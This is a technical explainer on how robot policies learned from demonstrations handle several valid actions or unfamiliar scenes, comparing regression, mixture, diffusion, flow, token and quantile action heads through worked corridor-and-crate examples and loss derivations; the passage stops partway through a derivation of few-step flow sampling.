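# How robot policies learned from demonstrations behave when several actions fit or the scene is new

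## The problem and the kinds of policy

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. Operators steer the robot through a task many times, a computer records their commands together with the sensor readings, and a neural network learns to produce similar commands from similar readings. Much of the current work on robot arms that act from camera images uses this method. The problem is that operators do not all act the same way in the same situation.

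Suppose a wheeled robot has to get past a 60-centimetre-wide crate in the middle of a corridor. In half of the recordings, the operator steered the robot left and passed 70 centimetres from the crate's centre, and in the other half the operator steered it right and passed at the same distance. Both routes are fine, but a route halfway between them would run into the centre of the crate.

A robot's *policy* is the learned function that turns its observations into actions. An *observation* is what the policy receives at one moment: camera images, usually the positions of the joints, and sometimes a written instruction. A *demonstration* is one recorded run, a sequence of observations each paired with the operator's action. *Behaviour cloning* means fitting the policy to those pairs by supervised learning. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and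 colleagues (2026) say it is popular because the robot needs no practice runs and nobody has to write a reward function.

A *mode* is one of several clearly separate groups of actions that demonstrators took in the same situation. Datres and colleagues formalise this by requiring that, for an observation $s$, the demonstrated actions fall into a finite number $K(s)$ of sets $C_1(s), C_2(s), \dots$, and that the smallest distance between any two sets, $\Delta(s)$, is greater than zero. If every operator kept within 5 centimetres of the usual line, the gap between the two modes at the crate would be 130 centimetres. The number of modes depends on where the robot is, with two in front of the crate and one in the empty corridor behind it. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, describe the same pattern in a navigation task where the robot has a choice at a junction and none at a narrow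 gate.

Most current policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, and execute all or part of it before taking a new observation. Executing more of the chunk makes the motion smoother, but the later actions are based on older information.

### Why the right action can be unclear

Sometimes several actions are equally good, as with the crate, or with a robot arm that can put its hand in one place using different joint settings. Datres and colleagues use the arm as their standard example, in which the average of two valid joint settings may not be a solution. When the options are equally good, the robot can take any of them, provided it sticks to the one it takes.

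The problem is different when the policy lacks information that the demonstrators had. For example, the operators may have gone left whenever the delivery point was behind a door on the left, and the camera cannot see the door. The recordings still show half the trips going left and half going right, but only one side is correct on any given trip. A policy that reproduced this split perfectly would be wrong half the time. An instruction that hardly affects the policy's output is as little help as a missing one.

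More information solves this problem, and developers of large robot models have begun to supply it. Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.7, released in April 2026, on recordings that mix different strategies with clumsy runs and failures. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues expected a policy trained naively on this mixture to average the modes, so they labeled each recording with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot made a mistake in a given segment, and in some cases an image of the intended next state. In the corridor example, a label reading "left" would reduce the number of modes from two to one.

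The remaining source of uncertainty is a state unlike anything in the training data, or *out-of-distribution*. The observation may be clear, but the demonstrations don't show what to do. For example, a person who saw a crate against the left wall would readily go right, but the recordings contain no example of anyone driving past a crate in that position. Such states are common. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that expert demonstrations rarely cover the states a deployed policy encounters, including failures and recoveries. A robot also creates unfamiliar states itself, because a small error takes it off the recorded paths and makes the next observation slightly different from the training data.

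### Averaging, commitment, switching and replay

*Averaging* means producing an action that lies between modes, as when a robot that could pass a crate on the left or the right drives straight at it. *Commitment* means choosing one mode and staying with it, even if the choice is arbitrary. According to *MOSS* (2026), which proposes a way to steer that choice, random sampling largely determines which mode an ordinary generative policy executes. When the recordings are uneven, the odds of each mode tend to follow its share of them. If 90 of 100 recordings went left, the robot would then go left about nine times in ten.

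*Switching* means leaving one mode for another partway. A robot that turns left for one chunk and right for the next can run into the crate even though each chunk was sensible. Its path looks much like that of an averaging robot, so telling the two apart requires inspecting the chunks. *Replay* happens in unfamiliar scenes, when the policy outputs an action memorised from training that no longer fits. If the crate is moved 70 centimetres to the left, the robot swerves left as it did before and hits it. A replayed action is well within a mode, so it can't be identified by its shape.

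*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares four policies on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The policy the paper proposes used both sides across runs but kept to one side within each run. The Behavior Transformer (BET), an earlier method that draws the action for each time step separately, failed to commit to a side. The other two methods favoured one side, so they got round the block but lost the variety in the data. The comparison covers a single state and the best version of each policy, so it illustrates these behaviours but does not measure how often they occur.

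A *task failure* is a run that does not reach its goal. A *dangerous action* is one that can hurt somebody or break something, whether or not the run succeeds. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish robustness, which is maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, from safety, which is keeping risks within stated limits. A robot that stops in front of the crate has failed without harming anyone. If it hits a bystander's foot on the way round, a benchmark that only checks arrival still counts the run as a success. Averaging can also be harmless. In one of the tasks that Jia and colleagues built, a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, and a gripper that closes somewhere between the two may grasp nothing.

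### How each kind of policy produces an action

In a *regression policy*, the simplest kind, a network reads the observation and outputs the action chunk in one pass. No step is random, so the same observation always gives the same chunk. Training brings this output as close as possible to the demonstrated actions. If closeness is measured by squared distance, the best output is their mean. For the crate, with recordings split evenly between left and right, the mean is 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 70 = 0 centimetres from its centre. If seven recordings in ten went left, the mean would be 28 centimetres left of centre, which is still within the crate.

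A *mixture policy* outputs a centre, a width and a weight for each of several bell curves. The computer picks one curve at random according to the weights and draws the action from it. For the crate, two curves would be enough, one for each side. But the designer has to fix the number of curves beforehand, and Chi and colleagues point out that this is hard when the output is a whole sequence of actions.

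*Latent-variable policies* represent the choice of action with a hidden code. During training, an encoder network compresses the observation and the demonstrated action into the code, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from the observation and the code. If training goes well, some codes come to represent left and others right. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the policy samples a code from a distribution called the prior and decodes it. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a widely used policy for two-armed robots, is trained this way, but Gao and colleagues note that at run time it always decodes the mean of the prior, which makes it as deterministic as regression.

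In an *energy-based policy*, the network takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a single number, the energy. Training makes the energy low for demonstrated actions and higher for others. To act, the computer searches for the action with the lowest energy. The energy can have two separate low regions, one for each way around the crate. Training needs examples of wrong actions to raise the energy elsewhere, which Chi and colleagues name as a known cause of instability.

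*Diffusion policies* turn random noise into a chunk of actions by removing the noise in steps. During training, the computer adds noise of varying strength to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to estimate that noise. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise the network estimates, and repeats until a usable chunk remains. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 such steps and needed only 10 on the real robot, which took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

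*Flow policies* do much the same along a straight line. Let $\varepsilon$ be a sample of noise, $a$ a demonstrated chunk and $t$ a number between 0 and 1. Training picks points

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a$$

on the line between them and teaches the network the velocity $a - \varepsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. The robot's computer then draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in a few steps. Gao and colleagues show that, for noise and data joined in this way, a predicted velocity converts into a predicted noise and back, so the border between diffusion and flow is thin.

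A flow policy can keep left and right apart even though its training loss is also a squared error. Jia and colleagues explain that the network averages the velocities of conflicting demonstrations separately at each point along the way from noise to action. Different starting noise leads through different points to different actions, so the noise determines which action the policy takes when the observation fits several.

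*Autoregressive policies* write the action as a sequence of tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model writes text. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token given the earlier ones, and the computer selects one. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into numbers. An early token can determine that the path goes left, and the later tokens then continue that path. If the computer samples the tokens, the path can go to either side. If it always takes the most probable token, the same observation always gives the same side. Gao and colleagues point out that the network usually continues sequences from demonstrations during training but continues its own on the robot, where an early mistake can affect the rest of the sequence.

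In 1994 Christopher Bishop introduced mixture density networks, on which today's mixture policies are based, and one of his examples was a jointed robot arm that could reach a point in two ways. Most of the modern alternatives appeared between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 Mandlekar and colleagues tested mixtures on human demonstrations for robot arms, and Florence and colleagues proposed an energy-based policy called Implicit Behavioral Cloning. BET, from 2022, sorts the demonstrated actions into clusters and predicts the cluster. ACT and Diffusion Policy both appeared in 2023. Chi and colleagues reported that Diffusion Policy improved on earlier methods by an average of 46.9 per cent across 15 tasks, but it also predicted longer action sequences and trained more stably, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of representing several modes.

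### What current models use

A *vision-language-action model* is a large policy built on a pretrained image-and-text model, called the backbone. The backbone takes camera images and an instruction, and an action head turns the backbone's internal features into commands. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents four representative action heads, named FAST, OFT, PI and GR00T.

FAST encodes actions as tokens. The earlier models RT-2 and OpenVLA used one token for each coordinate of a single action, six for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. FAST takes a whole chunk of actions, converts it into frequencies much as audio compression does, rounds the result and merges common combinations into single tokens. It is unclear how much the rounding hurts performance. Gao and colleagues report that π0-FAST, a token version of Physical Intelligence's first model, matched the flow version with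 about a fifth of the training computation, but in the experiments in *Beyond Data Scaling*, a FAST head did much worse than a continuous head on the same kind of backbone. Models also don't have to generate tokens one after another. Discrete Diffusion VLA starts with every action token masked and fills them in over several rounds.

The OFT head uses plain regression. OpenVLA-OFT, the model it is named after, predicts all steps of an action chunk at once and is trained to minimize the absolute error. *ActionCache* (Oi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) divides vision-language-action models into autoregressive and diffusion-based ones, but OFT fits neither category.

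Physical Intelligence's π series uses flow heads. π0.7 has about five billion parameters, 860 million of them in the head. It combines two of the methods, using FAST tokens to supervise the backbone during training and the flow head to produce the commands. π0.7 is the newest named model on the company's website, but since October 2026 the company has also offered models it describes only as its latest through a test version of its API.

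NVIDIA's GR00T series also uses flow heads. *GR00T N1* (2025) pairs a backbone that runs ten times a second with a faster action module. *GR00T N1.6 3B*, NVIDIA's published description of a later version, describes how the model samples Gaussian noise, then uses the predicted velocity to reconstruct an action from it. Papers call this head a diffusion head about as often as a flow head, because its network is a diffusion transformer but it is trained with flow matching. Reconstruction takes few steps, with defaults of four for GR00T N1.6 and ten for π0.5, according to Oi and colleagues.

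NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a "world action model", on 9 November (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). According to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, one diffusion transformer predicts the coming camera images and the robot's actions together, so the model can also learn from videos of people, which contain no robot commands.

General-purpose models can now control robots without any action head, but they can be slow. 易 cites a score of 74.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, at 18.56 seconds per inference. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the knowledge of such models without the delay. It freezes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a backbone with 552 billion parameters, 276 times as many as the smallest backbone in the comparison, and trains only a flow head in the style of GR00T N1.7 on robot demonstrations. The commands still come from this head,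 which starts with random noise and takes four steps to produce each chunk of actions. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the head predicts 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the next prediction.

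## Theory: what each training objective asks for

Training any of these policies means adjusting a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible on the recordings. Each kind of policy has its own loss, and the action that minimises one can be a poor choice under another. The differences are easiest to see for an ideal learner, which has unlimited recordings, a network that can represent any function and a training procedure that always finds the minimum. If such a learner still drives into the crate, the loss is the cause, and more data or a bigger network won't fix it.

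In the corridor, let −1 stand for passing 70 centimetres to the left of the crate's centre and +1 for passing 70 centimetres to the right. The crate then spans −0.43 to +0.43. Suppose 60 per cent of the recordings show a pass on the left and 40 per cent a pass on the right, and the policy observes nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

### Squared and absolute error

If a regression policy outputs the action $y$, its expected squared error is

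$$0.6\,(y+1)^2+0.4\,(y-1)^2=y^2+0.4y+1.$$

This is smallest at $y=-0.2$, the mean of the demonstrated actions, where it equals 0.96. Going left with the majority would give 1.6. The ideal policy therefore aims 14 centimetres left of the crate's centre, where no operator ever drove, and always hits the crate. Ignoring the robot's width, the mean would clear the crate only if more than 71 per cent of the operators had gone the same way.

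With the absolute error, the expected loss for any $y$ between the two modes is

$$0.6\,(y+1)+0.4\,(1-y)=1+0.2y,$$

which keeps falling all the way to $y=-1$. The ideal output is now the median of the demonstrated actions, and the robot goes left on every run. OpenVLA-OFT has a head of this type. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose it for its speed and simplicity, but they acknowledge that it may struggle when the demonstrations are truly multimodal.

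The 0.2 in the formula is the difference between the two shares, so the slope flattens as the split becomes more even. At 50:50 the loss is 1 everywhere between the modes, so driving through the middle has the same loss as going round. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on this case in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, with one demonstration to each side of an obstacle. Their absolute-error policy output a single command between the two demonstrated ones.

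When a clear majority of operators choose the same side, the median falls within their range, but it still isn't a typical action. If the majority go left and spread evenly between 65 and 75 centimetres from the centre, the median of all the recordings is 66.7 centimetres. That is near the inner edge of the group, because half of all the recordings, not just half of those on the left, must lie on each side of the median.

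When actions have several coordinates, the median can fail even without a tie. The absolute error adds up over the coordinates, so the ideal policy outputs the median of each coordinate separately. Suppose a robot has to press a button once during a chunk of three steps, and equal numbers of operators pressed it at the first, second and third steps. With 1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, the demonstrated chunks are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Two thirds of the values in each coordinate are 0, so the medians are (0,0,0) and the robot never presses the button. Even perfect training gives this result, because the average absolute error is 1 for (0,0,0) and 1.33 for each demonstrated chunk.

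Gao and colleagues also warn that minimizing the absolute error can combine coordinates from different actions into an invalid chunk. With exact actions like these, and ignoring ties, this can happen only when there are at least three modes and none has more than half of the recordings. If one action has more than half, its value in each coordinate is the median, so the medians reproduce that action.

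### Losses on probabilities

Most of the other policies output a probability distribution over actions. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to each demonstrated action. If the policy goes left with probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q),$$

which has its minimum at $q=0.6$. There the loss is 0.67. A policy that went left 90 per cent of the time would score 0.98, because it would give a probability of only 10 per cent to something that happens 40 per cent of the time. Datres and colleagues state the general result: with unlimited data, minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution is from the demonstrators'. The ideal policy copies the whole distribution, including the 60:40 split.

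The policy can do so only if its output can take that shape. A policy limited to a single bell curve would centre it at −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, and a third of the actions drawn from that curve would hit the crate. A mixture of two curves avoids this. Latent-variable policies add a second term to the loss, which penalises codes that stray from the prior, so their optimum also depends on the weight the designer gives that term.

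### Predicting tokens independently or in sequence

Token policies apply the logarithmic loss to each token. This loss ignores the distance between the values that tokens represent, so if the operator's token stands for −1, predicting −0.99 is penalized as much as predicting +1. Token policies therefore don't average the demonstrated actions, but the loss doesn't ensure that the predicted tokens fit together.

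Suppose that two tokens describe the robot's path, one for the front half of the crate and one for the back half, with −1 meaning left and +1 meaning right. The recordings contain (−1, −1) 60 per cent of the time and (+1, +1) 40 per cent of the time. A policy that predicts the two tokens independently learns the correct odds for each. But sampling them separately gives left-left with probability 0.36, right-right with probability 0.16 and a mismatched pair with probability 0.48, so nearly half of the paths would cut through the crate. With eight such tokens, 98 per cent of the samples would contain a mismatch.

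An autoregressive policy predicts each token in view of the earlier ones. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, write the probability of a whole chunk of tokens as a product. With $o$ for everything the policy receives as input, it is

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_N\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(z_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_{i-1},o).$$

Every distribution over sequences has this form, so an ideal autoregressive policy can match any of them. In the example, the first token is −1 with probability 0.6 and the second always equals the first, so mismatched pairs never occur.

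Independent prediction is faster. OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to generate the seven tokens for one time step, so a chunk of eight steps would need 56 passes through the network and more than two and a half seconds. Kim and colleagues tested a version that predicts all the tokens in one pass. Each position in the sequence can use information from the others, but not the tokens eventually drawn at those positions, so the tokens can still be mismatched. They acknowledge that parallel prediction may in theory be less expressive, but report no loss of performance in their tests. As a compromise, *FASTer* (2025) predicts tokens in blocks, with each block depending on the earlier ones.

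Taking the most probable token at each position also removes the mismatch. In the corridor this gives (−1, −1), a valid path, but for the button it gives (0,0,0), the same useless chunk as the median.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

The loss determines the probabilities, but the designer chooses how to turn them into an action. Sampling draws each token with its predicted probability, so an ideal autoregressive policy keeps the 60:40 split, and about 40 robots in 100 go right. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so all 100 robots go left, as they would with the median, even though the network has also learned the route to the right.

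With more than two modes, greedy decoding may not find the most common action. Suppose 40 per cent of the operators went left, 30 per cent went right at a wide distance and 30 per cent went right close to the crate. The most probable first token is "right", at 60 per cent, so the robot follows a route that only 30 per cent of the operators took.

A setting called the temperature allows intermediate choices. The computer raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T=1$ the split stays at 60:40, at $T=0.7$ it becomes 64:36, and as $T$ approaches zero the choice becomes greedy. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) decoded greedily on most tasks but used a temperature of 0.7 with two-armed robots. The randomness helped the policies leave the starting position, where the robot had hovered for a while in some of the recordings.

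Greedy decoding could leave the policy stuck at the starting position. If 60 per cent of the recorded chunks from there were idle, the policy would stay put, receive the same observation and repeat this forever. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would give it an 89 per cent chance of setting off within five chunks, provided that a single token determines whether it moves.

### What binning and FAST change

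The choice of vocabulary hardly matters for an ideal autoregressive learner, because rounding is the only possible source of error. Binning divides each coordinate's range into equal intervals, usually 256. In the corridor, one bin between −1 and +1 is about half a centimetre wide, so the two routes remain far apart.

For a real network, the vocabulary matters a great deal. Pertsch and colleagues trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and sampled the same curves at densities from 25 to 800 binned values. The error rose steeply with the sampling rate until the network only repeated the first value. In a densely sampled curve, each token is almost the same as the one before, so copying already gives a low loss and leaves little training signal. Robot data can be very dense. One second of movement in a T-shirt folding task takes 700 binned tokens, at 14 coordinates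 and 50 commands a second.

FAST reduces those 700 tokens to an average of 53, and it also moves the choice between modes to the start of the sequence. For each coordinate, it converts the $H$ steps of a chunk into coefficients

$$\hat a_k=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}a_t\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t+\tfrac12\right)k\right).$$

Low values of $k$ describe slow changes over the chunk, and high values describe fast ones. A path that stays at −1 for four steps has a coefficient of −4 at $k=0$ and zeros everywhere else. Binning would need four tokens that all mean "left", but here one number encodes the whole choice. FAST lists the lowest frequencies of all the coordinates first, then merges common combinations. One token can then cover several coordinates, so a single draw can determine the side for all of them.

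Chan and Kao tested how early in its output a policy settles on one action. They placed four blocks around a bowl and told a robot running π0-FAST to pick up "the block", without specifying which. They then replaced the first tokens of the policy's output with tokens for a movement towards one of the blocks and let the policy complete the sequence. With one token replaced, the robot took the intended block in 38 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With two replaced, it took the intended block every time, although full sequences were 8 to 36 tokens long. Replacing a later pair had less influence on which block the robot took, but the robot still picked one up and delivered it. In this model, at least, the first two tokens largely determine the mode, and the rest specify the details of the movement.

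Rounding in FAST can lose more detail than rounding in fine bins. *Beyond Data Scaling* attributes the weak results of its FAST head to lost detail in the timing and size of movements. Newer tokenisers learn their codes from data instead of using fixed frequencies. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its codes to preserve the actions' physical order, so a wrong token should cause a smaller error when it is close to the right one.

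### Diffusion and flow

For a flow policy, the corridor allows an exact calculation of how averaged velocities keep the two routes apart. If the noise comes from a standard bell curve, the ideal velocity at a point $x$ and time $t$ is

$$v(x,t)=\frac{m(x,t)-x}{1-t},\qquad m(x,t)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{xt}{(1-t)^2}-\tfrac12\ln 1.5\right).$$

Here $m$ is the average of the demonstrated actions that could have produced the point $x$ when mixed with noise. At $t=0$ the point is pure noise and contains no information about the action, so $m$ is −0.2 everywhere, the same mean as in plain regression. As $t$ grows, the point's position becomes a better indication of which mode it belongs to. At $t=0.8$, $m$ is practically +1 for a point at 0.3 and practically −1 for a point at −0.3, so the velocity moves each point toward the mode on its side.

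Paths in one dimension can't cross, so the lowest 60 per cent of starting noise values, those below 0.253, must lead to −1, and those above must lead to +1. An ideal diffusion policy also reproduces the 60:40 split, because its predicted noise can be converted into a velocity.

The calculation assumes infinitely many steps and a function that can jump at 0.253. A single step from the starting noise would land on −0.2 every time, and a smooth network can only approximate the jump.

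The side therefore varies at random from run to run, which does no harm if both routes are fine. But suppose the correct side depends on a delivery point that the policy can't see, and is left 60 per cent of the time. A policy that copies the demonstrators' 60/40 split at random will pick the correct side with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always goes left will be correct 60 per cent of the time.

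### Quantile outputs

Wang and colleagues designed their quantile head to describe a distribution in one pass through the network, without the repeated steps of a flow policy. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value below which a share $\tau$ of the actions fall, so the median is the quantile at level 0.5. The head predicts 21 quantiles for each coordinate, at evenly spaced levels from 0.025 to 0.975. It outputs the median and 20 positive gaps, then works outward from the median, adding gaps to get the higher quantiles and subtracting them to get the lower ones, which keeps the quantiles in order.

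Each quantile has its own version of the absolute error, the pinball loss

$$\rho_\tau(e)=\max\{\tau e,\,(\tau-1)e\},$$

where $e$ is the demonstrated action minus the prediction. At level 0.9, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, and this pushes the prediction upwards. In the corridor, the expected loss between the two modes has a slope of $0.6-\tau$. The best prediction is therefore −1 for every level below 0.6 and +1 for every level above it. An ideal head would place 13 of its quantiles at −1 and eight at +1, or as near to that as positive gaps allow, and so represent both routes.

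By default, the robot executes only the median and goes left. The other 20 quantiles still affect training. Wang and colleagues prove that nearby quantiles can make the median's updates less noisy, though the proof assumes that those quantiles are already accurate and that the gaps stay fixed.

The computer can also sample from the head by drawing a random level between 0 and 1 and interpolating linearly between the 21 quantiles. The interpolated value rises from −1 at level 0.595 to +1 at level 0.6425, and part of that range crosses the crate. About 2 per cent of all draws would fall in that part.

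A more serious limit is that the quantiles describe each coordinate separately and contain no information about which values go together. For the two-part path, drawing a separate rank for each coordinate gives a mismatched pair 48 per cent of the time, the same rate as with independent tokens. Using the same rank for both coordinates fixes the mismatch in this example, because both ranks are then on the same side of 0.6.

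But that is an assumption about the data, and it can be wrong. For example, an arm might avoid an obstacle by turning its shoulder and elbow in opposite directions, with (−1, +1) in 60 per cent of the recordings and (+1, −1) in 40 per cent. A shared rank below 0.4 then gives (−1, −1), and one above 0.6 gives (+1, +1). Only the ranks in between give a demonstrated action, so 80 per cent of the draws are invalid, compared with 48 per cent when each joint's rank is drawn separately.

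### What the derivations leave out

With finite data, even the median's choice of side is partly luck. If operators go left 60 per cent of the time, a set of ten recordings will show a majority for the right in 17 per cent of cases and a tie in another 20 per cent. A camera also hardly ever records exactly the same image twice. Each training image then comes with a single action, and a large enough network can fit every one of them without averaging. The loss alone doesn't determine how the network generalises between those images.

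Trained networks can therefore behave quite differently from the ideal. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled flow policies in states chosen for their ambiguity. In one state from Push-T, the task with the T-shaped block, going left and going right were equivalent, but all the samples went to the same side. Chi and colleagues had seen their diffusion policy use both sides on that task. The one-sided result may be due as much to uneven demonstrations near the chosen state as to the network, so it doesn't refute the derivation. It does show that a policy's training objective is not enough to predict whether it will vary its route.

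The losses also score each chunk separately, while a run consists of many. If a robot picked left or right again at each of three successive chunks, with 60:40 odds every time, all three choices would agree in only 28 per cent of runs. Usually the odds shift after the first chunk, because once the robot has moved left, the camera shows the crate from the left, and nearly all the recordings with such a view continue left.

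The same shift can help a regression policy avoid the crate. A robot that starts by drifting towards −0.2 reaches views that are more common in recordings that went left, so its output may move further left with each new observation. Whether it turns in time depends on how far from the crate it starts and how often it takes a new observation, and none of these losses includes either quantity.

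## Theory: why smooth generators leave actions between the options

In the corridor, an ideal flow policy jumps from left (−1) to right (+1) at a starting noise value of 0.253. A neural network can't jump, because its output changes continuously with its input. Near 0.253, its output has to pass through the values between −1 and +1, which include the crate's position. The noise values that the generator turns into actions between modes form the *bridge region*.

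### How wide the bridge has to be

The width depends on how steep the map from noise to actions is. The map's *Lipschitz constant* $L$ is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. With $L=10$, two noise values that are 0.01 apart give actions at most 0.1 apart.

Suppose the operators split evenly, so the two modes at −1 and +1 are equally likely. They are 2 apart, so any noise value that leads to one mode must be at least 2/10 = 0.2 away from any value that leads to the other. For both modes to get the same share, this interval has to sit in the middle of the bell curve, from −0.1 to 0.1. Its probability is

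$$2\Phi(0.1)-1\approx 0.08,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$. At least 8 per cent of the samples therefore fall in the gap. Not all of them hit the crate, which takes up 0.86 of the 2 units, but at least 3.4 per cent of all samples do. To get the share in the gap below 1 per cent, $L$ would have to be about 80.

If one mode is rare, the bridge lies in the tail of the bell curve, so few samples fall on it. With $L=10$ and only 1 per cent of robots going right, at least 0.7 per cent end up in the gap. That is a small share of all robots, but it is about seven failures for every ten robots that take the rare route.

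Adding noise dimensions doesn't help. A chunk of 16 steps with seven coordinates starts from 112 noise values, but by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a flat border between the two modes is still the best arrangement, and it gives the same 8 per cent. Noise with a larger spread would help, since a gentler map could then separate the modes. But Jia and colleagues found that training converged more slowly as they increased the noise variance, and that the success rate eventually dropped.

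Mixture and token policies avoid the problem because they make a discrete choice. The computer picks a curve or a token by comparing a random number with a threshold, so the choice changes abruptly when the number crosses the threshold.

### How many modes a generator can hold

Datres and colleagues extend the argument to any number of modes. Their Proposition 2 states that

$$N_{\theta}^{(\tau)}(s)\le 1+\left\lfloor \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L_{\theta,s}}{\Delta(s)}\right\rfloor .$$

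Here $s$ is the observation, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\tau$ is a probability threshold. $N_{\theta}^{(\tau)}(s)$ is the number of modes that the policy gives a probability above $\tau$. $L_{\theta,s}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from standard normal noise to actions given $s$, and $\Delta(s)$ is the smallest distance between two modes. $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\tau$, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

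With a threshold of 10 per cent, the limit is $1+\lfloor 33.6\,L/D\rfloor$ modes, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $D$ is the distance. This limit is very loose, because it allows two modes as soon as $L/D$ reaches 0.03. A direct calculation shows that two modes require $L/D$ to be above 0.39. Two regions of noise that each have a probability of 10 per cent are farthest apart when they occupy opposite tails of the bell curve, below −1.28 and above 1.28, so the map must cover $D$ across a gap of 2.56.

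Most of the proof is as strict as the direct calculation. It widens each mode's region of noise by $D/2L$ on every side. The widened regions still can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives

$$N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+\frac{D}{2L}\right)\le 1.$$

For two modes, this is exactly the 0.39 above. The bound becomes loose in the last step, which replaces $\Phi$ with a simpler expression to get a closed formula.

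| Modes above 10 per cent each | Least $L/D$ in Proposition 2 | Least $L/D$ before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 8.2 |

At most nine modes can each have more than 10 per cent. A generator just steep enough for two such modes also passes the published test for nine, so at this threshold the proposition can't be used to predict how many modes a policy will keep.

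A corollary in the same paper is more useful, because it also counts the invalid samples. If $B$ is the share of samples outside every mode, and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, then

$$L\,B\ge (N-1)\,\frac{D}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

For the evenly split corridor with $L=10$ and a threshold of 46 per cent, the bound requires at least 4 per cent of samples to fall in the gap. This is half the true minimum because the proof counts only one side of the bridge. A generator that keeps all the modes must therefore be steep or produce many invalid actions.

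Proposition 2 concerns the whole diffusion sampler, which can be very steep even if its network is not, because the sampler applies the network many times and the stretching multiplies. Ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.26 stretch them about tenfold in total, and ten steps with a factor of 2 stretch them 1,024-fold. The proposition is therefore compatible with an earlier result. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proved a similar limit for networks that turn noise into data in one pass, but found in experiments that diffusion models did not have this problem.

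### Why trained networks fall short of the jump

The ideal velocity field also becomes steeper as the noise disappears. In the corridor, its slope at the point that divides left from right is 2 halfway through the process, 95 at $t=0.8$ and 890 at $t=0.9$. A network can easily fit the field early in the process but tends to smooth it later. Datres and colleagues warn that training methods that limit a network's steepness for stability make this smoothing worse.

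Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from the model. Some fell between neighbouring curves, where there was no training data. Because the distribution was simple, the researchers could calculate the exact function the network was supposed to learn. At low noise, this function had sharp jumps between the curves, and the network had learned a smoothed version. When they ran the sampler with the exact function instead of the network, no samples fell between the curves. The sampler took 1,000 steps, so the in-between samples were not caused by too few steps.

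More training data reduced the number of in-between samples. So did moving the third curve from 3 to 4. This is surprising because, for a fixed Lipschitz constant, a wider gap needs a wider bridge. The trained map must have been steeper across the wider gap, probably because when modes are far apart, most samples move to one side while the noise is strong and the ideal function is still gentle. In a two-dimensional grid of 25 modes, the model blended only nearest neighbours. If robot policies behave the same way, they are more likely to blend two grasps a few centimetres apart than two routes on opposite sides of a crate.

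### What too few steps do

Even a perfectly learned flow averages if the sampler takes too few steps. The usual sampler, Euler's method, multiplies the velocity at the current point by the length of the step and adds the result to the point. For an even split between −1 and +1, the ideal velocity is still $(m-x)/(1-t)$, but the average demonstrated action $m$ simplifies to

$$m(x,t)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{xt}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

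Generation starts from a noise value $z$. At $t=0$, $m$ is 0 and the velocity is $-z$. A single step of length 1 therefore ends at $z-z=0$, so every robot drives straight at the centre of the crate. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) gives the general result that one step returns exactly the mean of the training data, whatever the starting noise.

With two equal steps, the first ends at $z/2$. There $m$ equals $\tanh(z)$, so the velocity is $2\tanh(z)-z$, and the second step ends at

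$$\frac z2+\frac12\bigl(2\tanh(z)-z\bigr)=\tanh(z).$$

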